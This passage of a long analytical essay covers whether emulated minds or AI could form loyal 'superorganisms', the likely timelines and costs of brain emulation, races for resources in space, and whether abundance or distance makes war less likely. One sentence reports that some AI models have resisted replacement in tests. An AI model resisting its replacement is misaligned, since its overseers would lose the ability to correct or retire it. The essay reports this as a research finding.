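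The loyalty that makes superorganisms dangerous could also help them keep agreements. Suppose two rival states are each run by copies of a different mind. Shulman proposes that both states contribute members to joint inspection teams, which would run inside an open-source program designed to prevent tampering. Every member would see the same sensor feeds and could raise the alarm independently. The teams could send only short, public messages, to prevent anyone from hiding secrets in them, and would regularly be reset to a saved version that had seen nothing.

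Resetting emulated inspectors would make it safer to let them near military secrets, because they could forget where a submarine was, unlike human inspectors. The remaining difficulty is that a host country could secretly control the computer they run on, then show them false images or copy their memories before each reset. If the rivals could solve that problem, they might add more powers and duties to the inspection system until it amounted to a singleton.

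### Hanson's competing clans

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agrees that shared values make it easier for a group to act together, but thinks they become harder to maintain as the group grows. The parts of one brain coordinate better than the members of a family, and a small team coordinates better than a nation. Copies that do different jobs would adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept resetting all its members to the same saved state would lose much of this learning.

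If a copy needs a week to catch up on a project and its owner replaces it after four weeks, it spends a quarter of its working life catching up. The owner could save its state after the first week and start later copies from there. But the saved copy would already have begun to diverge from the original, so the owner would have to test its loyalty again. An organisation with thousands of specialised jobs would need a separate test for each one.

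Hanson also thinks ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would live only as long as it could pay for its hardware, much as farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to stop outsiders from robbing or enslaving them. Once a legal system protected those rights, applying them between copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

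In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects a different society, in which the economy doubles every month or so and most emulations are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. The copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. Many copies exist only long enough to finish one task. Hanson therefore accepts much of what Shulman says about copying and deletion, but they disagree about how large a group can become before its members' interests diverge, and so about whether one group could rule.

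Hanson's objection is strong for research and management, where experience matters most. It is weaker for guards, inspectors and soldiers, whose duties change slowly and whom an owner could replace every day. A government of identical loyalists might run a poor economy and still have an army that never disobeyed. Hanson's evidence about the disadvantages of shared values also comes from animals and people, who can't copy an adult mind. A reader of his reply added that a superorganism's members need only agree to obey the same command and could differ about everything else. By contrast, identical copies of a selfish person would fight over the same computer despite sharing all their values.

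### Why competition might remove what people value

Even if no single clan could take over, competition among clans might have a bad result that none of them wanted. According to Shulman, Nick Bostrom warned in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* that happiness, humour and even conscious experience could largely disappear this way.

Suppose that two lineages of equal size compete. One puts all its income into making more copies, and the other spends a tenth of its income on music, friendship and rest. By the time the first has doubled 30 times, the second has doubled only 27 times and makes up a ninth of the population. If the first lineage doubles every three weeks, this takes less than two years. If it doubles every 20 years, this takes six centuries, which would leave far more time to notice the problem and respond.

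Thirty doublings mean a billionfold increase, so the lineages would probably run short of materials or energy before then. They would then compete for existing computers, and emulations that spent a tenth of their time not working could be unable to pay the rent. Owners could also feel forced to try risky changes to the software. Shulman notes that a change might increase output but also the risk of insanity or a shift in values, and that any group that refused it could fall below subsistence.

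Bostrom's argument assumes that the things people value would make workers less productive. But friendship and humour have survived evolution so far, perhaps because they help people cooperate. His worry would still apply if an employer could keep the useful behaviour and remove the feeling. Property would also protect some emulations. An emulation that owned its computer outright would not have to earn rent, so it could write poetry for as long as the law protected its ownership.

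The law is the weak point in that defence. A country that protected idle owners might grow more slowly than one that took their hardware, and might eventually lose that hardware in a war. Bostrom therefore thinks a singleton is necessary. A single authority could limit copying or tax the most ruthless lineages without fearing a rival that did neither.

Shulman accepts that superorganisms make a singleton easier to create, which reduces the danger of endless competition but increases the danger of a world ruler with terrible values. He suggests choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, so that any group that comes to dominate descends from people who wished others well. But emulation developers in a race would have the same incentive as AI developers to skimp on precautions.

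### Sudden arrival and stolen computers

The danger from emulations could also depend on which part of the technology arrived last. Emulation requires fast enough computers, detailed brain scans and an understanding of how brain cells work. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that an early arrival would probably be safer, because slow computers would make the effects more gradual. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Nick Bostrom thinks the order in which these parts arrived would determine how much warning people had.

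Suppose there are 100 million advanced AI chips when scientists learn the last fact about brain cells that they need for emulation. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, 5,000 can run at once, which is fewer people than work at many universities. If each needs only 20 chips, five million can run, and they might appear within weeks. Other countries could then face a large new workforce, or army, before agreeing on any rules.

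Eckersley and Sandberg suggest it may also be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them. There would then be more emulations at first, presumably because many scans would be waiting when someone worked out how to run them. If the first emulations came from thousands of different people, any one person's copies would have less of a head start. Eckersley and Sandberg consider this prediction weaker than the one about slow computers, and more dependent on the scenario. Scanning early also conflicts somewhat with the other advice, because a large starting population makes the change less gradual.

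Eckersley and Sandberg's other main concern is theft. An emulation has to run on a computer, so a hacker who takes over the computer can stop, enslave or replace the emulation. If the hacker is also an emulation, it could then run copies of itself on the stolen machine and use them to attack others. If each captured computer allowed the capture of one more, a group that began with 1 per cent of the world's computers would need seven rounds to control them all. In a scenario they call "The Attacker Always Wins", rivals would have a strong reason to strike first. Emulations would threaten international stability much less if their owners could reliably protect computing time as property.

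Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on open research also depends on whether computers can be made secure. If they can, Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer to publish emulation methods and software, because more countries and companies would have a chance to keep up and a surprise lead would be less likely. If computers are hopelessly insecure, publication may be more dangerous, since it could give every attacker software to run on the machines they took over. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness because they see some reason to think that good security is possible. AI has given both attackers and defenders new tools since they wrote, so a government would need to reassess computer security before taking that advice.

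### Could emulations arrive in time to matter?

To emulate a particular person, scientists would have to record the structure of that person's brain and know the rules by which its cells respond and change. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that today's electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to image a human brain. A newer method, which like electron microscopy destroys the brain, swells the tissue until optical microscopes can resolve the connections. It might cut the time to 16,000 machine-years, at a cost of roughly $4 billion.

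The rules for learning are probably the harder part. A model without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. If scientists got the rules slightly wrong, the emulation might still talk like the original person but gradually change, as some people do on long-term medication. This would be a serious problem if someone had chosen the emulation for its loyalty, because it might not stay loyal.

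No animal model yet meets the definition of an emulation used here. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections for nearly four decades. The most advanced model of the worm reproduces its basic movements but can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm. Researchers completed a map of the adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and models based on it have had some success with particular circuits. In two prominent fly models, researchers set unknown values by training the model on behaviour or a task, so a good result does not prove that the model works the way a fly does. Nobody has a complete map of a mouse's brain. Also in 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real speed, but no map of a human brain's connections existed for them to copy.

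According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation could cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the costs could be wrong by a factor of ten and the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later than that. The 2026 estimate puts the earliest plausible date in the mid-2040s unless AGI speeds up the work. By the same estimate, emulation would take about six months even with AGI's help if nearly everything went right the first time, and more likely over a year, because growing cells and processing tissue take time. Emulations would therefore almost certainly arrive after AGI.

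They would also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip an hour, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Running at its maximum of about five times human speed, it could do a 2,000-hour working year in 400 hours, at a cost of $8 million to $32 million. A senior professional paid $200 an hour would cost $400,000 for the same year. According to the author's note, the ideas are human but Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, so these figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

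Given these hardware requirements, Shulman's police state is far out of reach. If every emulation worked at five times human speed and watched five people, a country of ten million would need two million emulations. At 20,000 chips each, that is 40 billion chips. The 2026 estimate puts the world's supply at the equivalent of 40 million chips by the end of the year, enough for 2,000 emulations if people used the chips for nothing else.

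Those are today's prices, but emulations may be decades away. If computing halves in price every two and a half years, it will be nearly 200 times cheaper by 2045, and an hour of an emulation's work will cost about $20 to $80. Memory may get cheaper more slowly, but by then cost relative to human labour might not be the main obstacle. Emulations would also have to compete with AI. The 20,000 chips that could run one emulation today could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and AI developers can use better designs than the brain's.

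A ruler might still want emulations more for their loyalty than their labour. A hundred emulated ministers and generals would need two million chips, about 5 per cent of the expected 2026 stock, and could oversee a much larger AI workforce. The ruler would have to find trusted people who were willing to die in the scanner, and hope that their copies had not changed. According to the 2026 estimate, emulations would probably not be more trustworthy than AI systems, which developers can examine and adjust more easily.

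If AGI comes first, much of Shulman's argument will apply to it. Companies already routinely start and stop copies of AI models, and they can train a model to be loyal rather than find a loyal person to emulate. Some models have resisted replacement in tests, so willing self-sacrifice is not guaranteed with AI either. But superorganisms made of AI systems could appear well before anyone could build one from human minds.

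### Would emulation research speed up dangerous AI?

Some people hope that emulations could make the arrival of more powerful AI safer. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons: people have long experience of human minds, emulations might inherit human motives, and successful emulations of simpler animals would give some warning. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that a world of emulations would not be a stable end point but might help people build safe AI.

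The opposing case is that emulation research would help AI developers long before it produced a complete emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished human emulation could be very valuable because it might stop others from building dangerous AI. But researchers would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one type of neuron learns, and AI companies could use these in their own systems. Where researchers lacked data, they would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, which would make the result more capable but less human. A secret project could publish nothing until it had finished, but according to the essay, such a large project would be unlikely to prevent leaks.

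One reader who mostly agrees with the essay makes an exception for some projects, including mapping the brain's connections. A map shows what is connected to what without explaining how the brain learns, so it would give AI developers less to copy. The 2026 estimate also suggests that the danger is small on average. By its calculation, spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. But an average can hide a rare disaster, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing AGI forward by three years also works out at about a day.

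Developing emulations first would also mean going through two dangerous transitions, which 80,000 Hours mentions as a reason for caution. Suppose that building powerful AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that introducing emulations first carries a 10 per cent risk of its own. The longer route is safer only if emulations nearly halve the later risk from AI, to below about 11 per cent.

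Participants in a 2011 workshop gave an 85 per cent chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation. They leaned, by a very narrow margin, towards thinking that faster emulation research would increase the risk from AI. Some of the disagreement is about the lives emulations would lead. *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* notes that some people consider emulations on subsistence wages an abomination, while others see a vast number of lives worth living.

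Since then, AI has advanced mainly through larger models and more data, with little help from brain scans. That weakens both the hope that emulations will come first and the fear that emulation research will determine when AGI arrives. In the 2026 estimate, the case for emulation research is strong only if governments halt AI development worldwide for long enough to finish that research. The estimated chance that this happens and that emulations are useful is about 1 per cent, the product of two guesses of 10 per cent. Under such a ban, partial emulations could be more dangerous than they are now, because they might give anyone trying to evade it a new way to build powerful AI.

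## Could the first to reach the solar system's resources dominate the rest?

Rivals with roughly equal power on Earth after AGI arrives could still compete for resources in space. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and asteroids, the Moon and other planets hold far more of many materials that are scarce here. No state owns any of this, so a country or company that took most of it could become far stronger than everyone else without conquering anyone.

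### Industry without people

Crews make work in space expensive because they need air, water, food, protection from radiation and a way home. Robots run by AI would need only power, materials and spare parts. If they could also build more robots from what they mined, their owner would have to launch only a small first factory. A 100-tonne factory that doubled in size every year would weigh about 105 million tonnes after 20 years. All the human-made objects now orbiting Earth weigh nearly 15,000 tonnes, according to Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025).

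No existing machine can copy itself from rock and sunlight, and chips would be especially hard to make in space. If 1 per cent of the factory's mass had to come from Earth, its owner would need to launch about a million tonnes over the 20 years. The world launched about 2,000 tonnes in 2024. Space industry would therefore depend heavily on Earth until robots could make almost everything themselves.

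AI could bring that point closer. The forum post *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that if AI packs a century of growth into a decade, anyone who thought space development plausible this century should now think it plausible within two decades. That timeline may be too short, because AI would speed up design more than testing. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years to fetch a small sample from an asteroid.

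The first large AI project in space may be data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. Google, SpaceX and Blue Origin are all interested in the idea. In a study listed on Forethought's *Our research* page, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse say that orbital data centres are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030, but they think orbital solar power could eventually be cheaper than any energy source on Earth if launch costs fall far enough.

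### The resource grab

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a leader could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting material one by taking unclaimed resources. They compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Russia still draws much of its power from that land. In space, a leader might dominate others without fighting them or even making them poorer. Russia's expansion was not peaceful, so the comparison is stronger evidence that territorial gains last than that they can be made without war. But asteroids have no inhabitants to resist, and other powers might not object until it was too late to stop the leader.

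Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the contest into three stages. Actors first compete for control of Earth, using AI and machines that copy themselves. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If several powers still remain, they compete to settle other stars. Stone guesses that the first stage would settle about 70 per cent of humanity's long-term future, the second about 30 per cent and the third almost none. In his view, whoever controlled the solar system could stop others from leaving it, and if several powers did get out, none could seize the whole galaxy.

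MacAskill and Moorhouse take the race to other stars more seriously, because they think a settled star system would be easy to defend and its first owners might keep it indefinitely. But their figures suggest that the solar system would come first. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute, so an actor with a large share of the Sun's output would have a great advantage over one without it.

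A Dyson swarm could grow very fast near the end of its construction, because each new collector would power the mining of material for more. In a plan that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013, robots take apart Mercury over 31 years and mine 99 per cent of the material in the last four. Even a partial swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

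Stone calculates that a rival who started four years after the leader's first collectors began work would need 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up. If the leader had spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion. A great power could afford that, but it might not be able to build and launch so much equipment in time. It might also fail to notice the project, since the leader could present the early work as ordinary asteroid mining. Stone thinks this disguise has only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and even then it wouldn't work for long. One of his readers thought even that estimate was too high, because most of the technology doesn't exist and developing it quickly would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme.

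Tom Davidson, commenting on Stone's argument, doubted that space adds much. He guessed that economies have so much room to grow on Earth that one could outgrow the rest before anyone left. Rough arithmetic supports him. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that fusion plants producing half as much power as Earth receives in sunlight would warm the planet by tens of degrees, but that much power is about 4,000 times what people use now. In the earlier equation for economies that grow faster as they get larger, the leader's share rises from 60 to 98 per cent by the time its output has grown a hundredfold.

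But if technology leaked fast enough to keep several powers evenly matched on Earth, space could still decide the contest between them. Stone adds that a country far behind on Earth might put everything into space and overtake the leader there. But anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too. Rivals who saw one power building it would also have strong reason to start at once, so long head starts may be rare.

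### What a head start is worth

RAND researchers McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas warn in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners often talk of a "first mover" without defining the term, while assuming that moving first is an advantage. The United States put people on the Moon in 1969 and gained no lasting hold on it. In a race for the solar system's resources, the first mover that matters is the first actor to have industry in space that can expand by itself.

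Suppose two rivals start with identical factories, the follower L years after the leader, and each industry doubles every d years. As with a lead in AI capability, the gap depends only on how many doublings fit into the head start, so the leader's industry is always 2^(L/d) times as large as the follower's. The leader's share of the total is

1 / (1 + 2^(−L/d)).

If both industries double every year and one starts a year earlier, the leader holds two thirds of what they have built when they meet, whether that happens after five years or 50. Other assumptions give very different results:

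| Doubling time | Head start | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 53% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 67% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 89% |
| 3 months | 1 year | 94% |
| 1 month | 1 year | 99.98% |

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan allows five years to build each collector, which makes the doubling time about five years. Stone suspects that advanced robots might need only days or weeks. These estimates span the whole table, from a near tie to complete dominance. A follower with a third of the total might well defend itself, but one with about a four-thousandth probably could not.

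A follower could also catch up by copying the leader's methods and improving on them. If it doubled every ten months while the leader took twelve, it would erase a one-year head start within five years. Starting with a factory twice as large as the leader's first one would erase it immediately.

Rivals could change the result more simply by agreeing beforehand to take half of the available resources each. With yearly doubling, the leader fills its half when the follower has a quarter of the total, then waits a year while the follower takes the rest. With monthly doubling, the wait is still a year, but the leader's industry is 4,096 times as large as the follower's when the wait begins. The commitment problem arises again here, because faster growth makes it harder to believe that the leader would stop.

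### Shutting others out

The leader might try to lock rivals out of space as well as outgrow them. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse distinguish soft lock-out (taking scarce assets such as the best lunar sites or orbits) from hard lock-out (using force to stop rivals' rockets). They see about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, with lock-out adding a little, and about a 5 per cent chance that such growth enables a decisive strategic advantage. These estimates are informed guesses, and are less alarming than Stone's view that a contest for the Sun could determine almost a third of the long-term future.

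The first to reach a resource could shut others out without using weapons. Open Lunar Foundation's *Regulation Without Appropriation* describes how the first operator at a lunar crater could set up a "temporary" work zone around the best ice, stay for decades and leave later arrivals with whatever remained. This would matter most for scarce resources such as lunar ice. Asteroids would be harder to monopolise because they are numerous and far apart.

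Hard lock-out would probably use weapons designed to stop missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Extending the Shield Upward* (2026) explains that satellites can detect a missile's engine within seconds of launch, so an interceptor in orbit could destroy the missile while it was still rising. A rocket carrying mining robots would be just as visible. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, judges that cheap launches have made missile defence from space more feasible than ever, but notes that China has invested in weapons to destroy satellites. A reader of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse's summary of his research, argued that gravity would favour whoever was already in orbit. But interceptors have to be spread around the whole planet, while a rival could launch its entire fleet from one place to try to break through.

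A shield that stopped every rocket would also stop nuclear missiles. Nuclear powers would therefore see it as a threat to their survival well before it was finished, and they could attack its satellites or the launch sites supplying them. Hard lock-out is most plausible for an actor that has already overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, but that actor would have little need for it.

Moorhouse also examined whether someone could block access to space by filling the orbits near Earth with debris. At present he expects about one fatal collision per two million launches, because a rocket crosses the crowded orbits in minutes. If each rocket meets an average of E fatal fragments, it gets through with probability e^(−E). After an accidental chain reaction of collisions, E would be 0.25 on a pessimistic estimate, and 78 per cent of rockets would still get through.

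Deliberate pollution could be much worse, since a rocket's chance of getting through falls exponentially with E, the number of harmful collisions it can expect. At E = 7, a rival would need about 760 launches for an even chance of getting one rocket through, and at E = 15 about 2.3 million. But shielding that made nine out of ten of those collisions harmless would cut E from 15 to 1.5, and 22 per cent of rockets would survive.

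Other countries would also probably intervene. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, and rivals could launch their own craft before debris blocked the way. Moorhouse concluded that debris is much less of a threat to space access than he first thought, though some better way of blocking launches may exist. He is more worried about the damage to satellites. States use them to detect missile launches and check compliance with arms treaties, so losing them could make a first strike more tempting.

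### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It lets them explore and use space, but does not say whether someone who mines an asteroid may keep the metal. *Return to the Moon* (2026) argues that the treaty permits in practice much of the exclusive control it bars in principle. For example, a state keeps jurisdiction over its own equipment, so it could use a base to keep others off the ground beneath it without claiming to own that ground.

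A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract in space. Critics complained that the United States had bypassed the United Nations committee responsible for such questions, but Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* describes the American position, under which a miner can own the pieces it removes from an asteroid but not the whole asteroid. This distinction works for a company that takes a few tonnes of metal, but it means little if robots remove the entire asteroid piece by piece.

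The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched with seven other countries in 2020, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty, though they are not a treaty themselves. They had 70 signatories by July 2026, according to The Space Review, but China and Russia have declined to sign and are building a separate framework for the Moon.

The 1967 treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and it bans military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies. It does not ban ordinary weapons in orbit, so interceptors would be legal. Stone thinks a Dyson swarm would also be legal.

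There is no international police force that could stop a violation of the treaty. States are responsible for what their companies do in space, and other governments could sanction a company or seize its property on Earth. Those measures work only while the company needs customers, chips or staff on Earth. A state can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think clear rules would help, because other countries would be more willing to intervene early against a plainly illegal grab.

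### Dividing the resources in advance

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects the default rule to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes resources first holds them indefinitely. One alternative is to delay large-scale use by banning it or requiring many countries to approve each claim. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* doubts that enough countries would agree to a long delay, because companies want the profits and governments fear an adversary will get ahead.

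Governments might find it easier to accept a rule that applied only later, because they would give up nothing today. MacAskill suggests one that takes effect when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. But from that size, the space economy would need fewer than seven doublings to match Earth's. Governments would have almost seven years to enforce the rule if the space economy doubled every year, and under seven months if it doubled every month.

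Agreements could also expire. The countries that created the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill favours this approach for space because nobody yet knows what a good division would be. But an actor that expected to be much stronger by the expiry date could wait for it.

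Private property would give miners a reason to invest. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, has proposed a system of property rights for space, which Tribune's *Capitalism's Latest Bright Idea* (2022) attacks as a way to enrich billionaires. New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space* cites the Oklahoma land rush, where unclear ownership had produced about 5,000 contested claims by 1892 and left farmers reluctant to sow land they might lose. Clear titles would prevent such disputes, but giving them to whoever arrived first would legalize the resource grab rather than prevent it.

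New America also considers a system like the law of the sea, under which no one owns the high seas. That would prevent permanent territories, but it would not stop the fastest miner from taking most of the metal, just as the largest fleets can take most of the fish.

Giving every person an equal share sounds fairer, but governments would have to decide who gets one. MacAskill asks whether to include future generations and digital people, and what to do about people who have no use for a distant star. Giving each emulation a share, like giving each one a vote, would favour whoever had the computers to run the most emulations. If people could sell their shares, a few owners might end up with the resources anyway.

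The best time to agree on any of these rules is before anyone knows who will lead. A state with an even chance of getting everything or nothing might gladly accept a guaranteed half. MacAskill similarly argues that a guaranteed 80 per cent of the wealth superintelligence could bring is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. This is persuasive for a state that mainly wants to be rich and safe, but less so for one that wants to dominate.

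Negotiating early can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Davies, Francois and Polanco (2024), in *Space Pirates, or, Subsidizing Industrial Sabotage in Outer Space*, explain why governments pay for research that could help their companies seize resources from others, even though international law would make those governments liable for the damage. The threat of conflict helps them get better terms in an agreement to outlaw it. Rivals that expected to negotiate over asteroids might therefore first develop ways to attack each other's mines.

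## Would expansion into space make war less likely?

Rivals might race to seize resources in space, but expansion could also make war less likely. There may be enough for everyone, rivals may be able to move far apart, and distance may make attacks hard to carry out. These arguments are separate, because rich neighbours can still fear each other, and a civilisation safe from conquest may still want more. Abundance reduces the motive to fight only for rivals who would be content with a large share. Distance protects settlements around other stars much better than it protects people on Earth, where any struggle over advanced AI would happen first.

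### Enough for everyone

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler asks how two rivals would behave if they expected AI to make both of them far richer. Suppose each now has 0.5 units of wealth, for a total of 1. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one rival takes 90 per cent of it, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and has good reason to resist. If the total grows a thousandfold, a rival who gets only 10 per cent of it has 100, or 200 times what it had before.

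Drexler also assumes that extra resources matter less to those who already have plenty. He measures value by the logarithm of what someone owns, so each doubling adds the same amount. Imagine that the rivals can split a million units equally or fight a war that gives each an even chance of ending up with everything or with a single unit. In natural logarithms, an equal split is worth

ln 500,000 ≈ 13.1,

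while the war is worth

½ ln 1,000,000 + ½ ln 1 ≈ 6.9.

Sharing is clearly better. A rival with these values would need about a 95 per cent chance of victory before it preferred war to receiving half the total. It would accept as little as 1,000 units, or 0.1 per cent of the total, to avoid a war it had an even chance of winning. Much of this caution comes from how little the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100,000 units instead of one, a 70 per cent chance of victory would be enough for the rival to prefer war.

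Abundance discourages war mainly when war would put the abundance at risk. Growth alone doesn't make seizing a larger share less rewarding on this logarithmic scale, because going from 50 to 90 per cent of the total adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total is 1 or 1,000. But a thousandfold expansion adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for each rival, and a war might prevent it. If a failed attempt to seize 90 per cent would stop the expansion and leave the aggressor with its present half, the aggressor needs a 92 per cent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If failure would only leave it with 10 per cent of the larger total, it needs a 73 per cent chance, the same as in a world that never grew.

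People may be easier to satisfy than a logarithmic utility function implies. In a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler notes that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million, although both would add the same amount of logarithmic utility.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) applies similar reasoning to hunter-gatherers. A forager with more food than she can use loses little by feeding a neighbour, who may save her life when she runs short. The paper connects this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. A civilisation with enough for its needs would have little reason to take over a galaxy. But even if most civilisations stopped expanding, any that continued would end up with most of the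 stars, and the rest would have to live alongside these larger neighbours.

### Wants that never level off

Nick Bostrom accepts that diminishing returns may make it easier than people expect to agree on sharing resources, according to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of part of his book. But he adds that returns may diminish less in future. A billionaire today has no time to enjoy more entertainment, but future resources might buy more time to live. An emulation could also spend its share on more copies of itself, and might value the millionth copy as much as the first.

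In the worked case, someone who values every unit equally would see almost no difference between an equal split, worth 500,000 units, and war, worth 500,000.5 before counting the damage. In the bargaining model, damage that stays fixed while the prize grows leaves less room for a deal. If fighting over a million units would cost each side 1,000, a side with more than a 50.1 per cent chance of winning would expect to get more from war than from an equal split. But the damage might grow with the prize, because powers that could wreck each other's solar collectors would have more to lose as they built more.

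These values need not be selfish. A person who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible also values the millionth star as much as the first. Two altruists like this who disagreed about which lives were worth creating could have as much to fight over as two selfish rulers.

Developers might be able to make AI systems averse to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training them to value each additional unit of resources less than the last, whatever their other goals turn out to be. Such a system would prefer a small guaranteed share to a risky attempt to seize everything. This would help only if the training worked and the systems' owners were equally cautious.

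Some goals stay competitive however much there is to share. If two governments each want to be the more powerful one, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Drexler accepts in his essay that the desire for power over others remains a problem, though he suggests that the rich could keep their lead while everyone lived well. In his talk, he predicts that fighting over the South China Sea will look absurd once everyone expects great abundance. That is persuasive about the fish and gas there, but less so about naval bases and national pride, which resources from asteroids can't replace.

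A rival's wealth can also be frightening because it can pay for weapons. Drexler hopes that states could build systems so plainly defensive that nobody would mistake them for preparations to attack. He claims that defences could be stable even between very unequal powers, but leaves the proof for later work. Without such defences, even a state that had everything it wanted might attack out of fear.

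### Moving apart

In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher argues that rivals who could not trust each other might still leave each other alone if they lived far enough apart. He expects isolated colonies to have less reason to fight if they share no resources, develop separate cultures and seldom communicate, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He thinks a growing population on a planet with limited resources looks more dangerous.

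How much separation reduces the risk of war depends on the distance. Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, warns against treating Mars, nearby stars and other galaxies as alike. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours. Messages to nearby stars would take years or decades, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires, and those empires still fought wars. Colonies would become strangers to one another only at distances of thousands of light years or more.

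People can also carry old quarrels with them. In 1754, British and French forces began fighting over the Ohio valley, an ocean away from either capital, partly because each country feared what the other would gain. A space colony that remained loyal to a power on Earth would matter to that power's enemies.

Moving away gets harder as settlement spreads. If settlers expand evenly in all directions and fill a sphere with a radius of 100 light years, 27 per cent of its volume lies within ten light years of the frontier. At a radius of 1,000 light years, only 3 per cent does, and settlers in the rest have neighbours on all sides.

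Ćirković points out that even if settlers took 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. A power that wanted more energy could take those instead of attacking anyone. But a group that wanted to escape a dangerous neighbour would be less safe, because the neighbour could travel to the same stars.

### How distance helps defenders

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilisations that each use the energy of an entire galaxy. They are 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Both have reached the limits of technology, neither can break the known laws of physics, and the defender has prepared for war.

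The attacker could combine lasers around a vast number of stars into a beam of 10³⁵ watts, about 260 million times the Sun's output. Blowing Earth apart takes roughly 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but his own figures imply the longer time.) The beam would travel at the speed of light, so the victims would have no warning.

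The attacker would also have to aim the beam based on an old view of the target. The attacker sees the other galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. Astronomers can predict the paths of stars and planets over such a period, but they can't predict the path of a habitat with engines. If a habitat changed its speed by 1 metre per second right after the attacker's last view of it, the habitat would end up about 1,000 times as far from its expected position as Earth is from the Sun, ignoring the gravity of nearby stars. Covering a circle of that radius with a beam as wide as Earth would take about 600 trillion shots.

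*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, says that Millidge's analysis of how light spreads as it travels is wrong by ten orders of magnitude. As a rule of thumb, the width of the spot of light is the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the laser array. For a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, the array would have to be nearly two million kilometres wide, about five times the distance to the Moon, to concentrate its light on an area the size of Earth. A civilisation that controlled a galaxy might still be able to build one, but the correction makes attacks harder and so supports the case for defence. According to the review, Millidge's main conclusion may survive.

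Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light. If a defender sees the launch, the warning in years is

D(1/v − 1),

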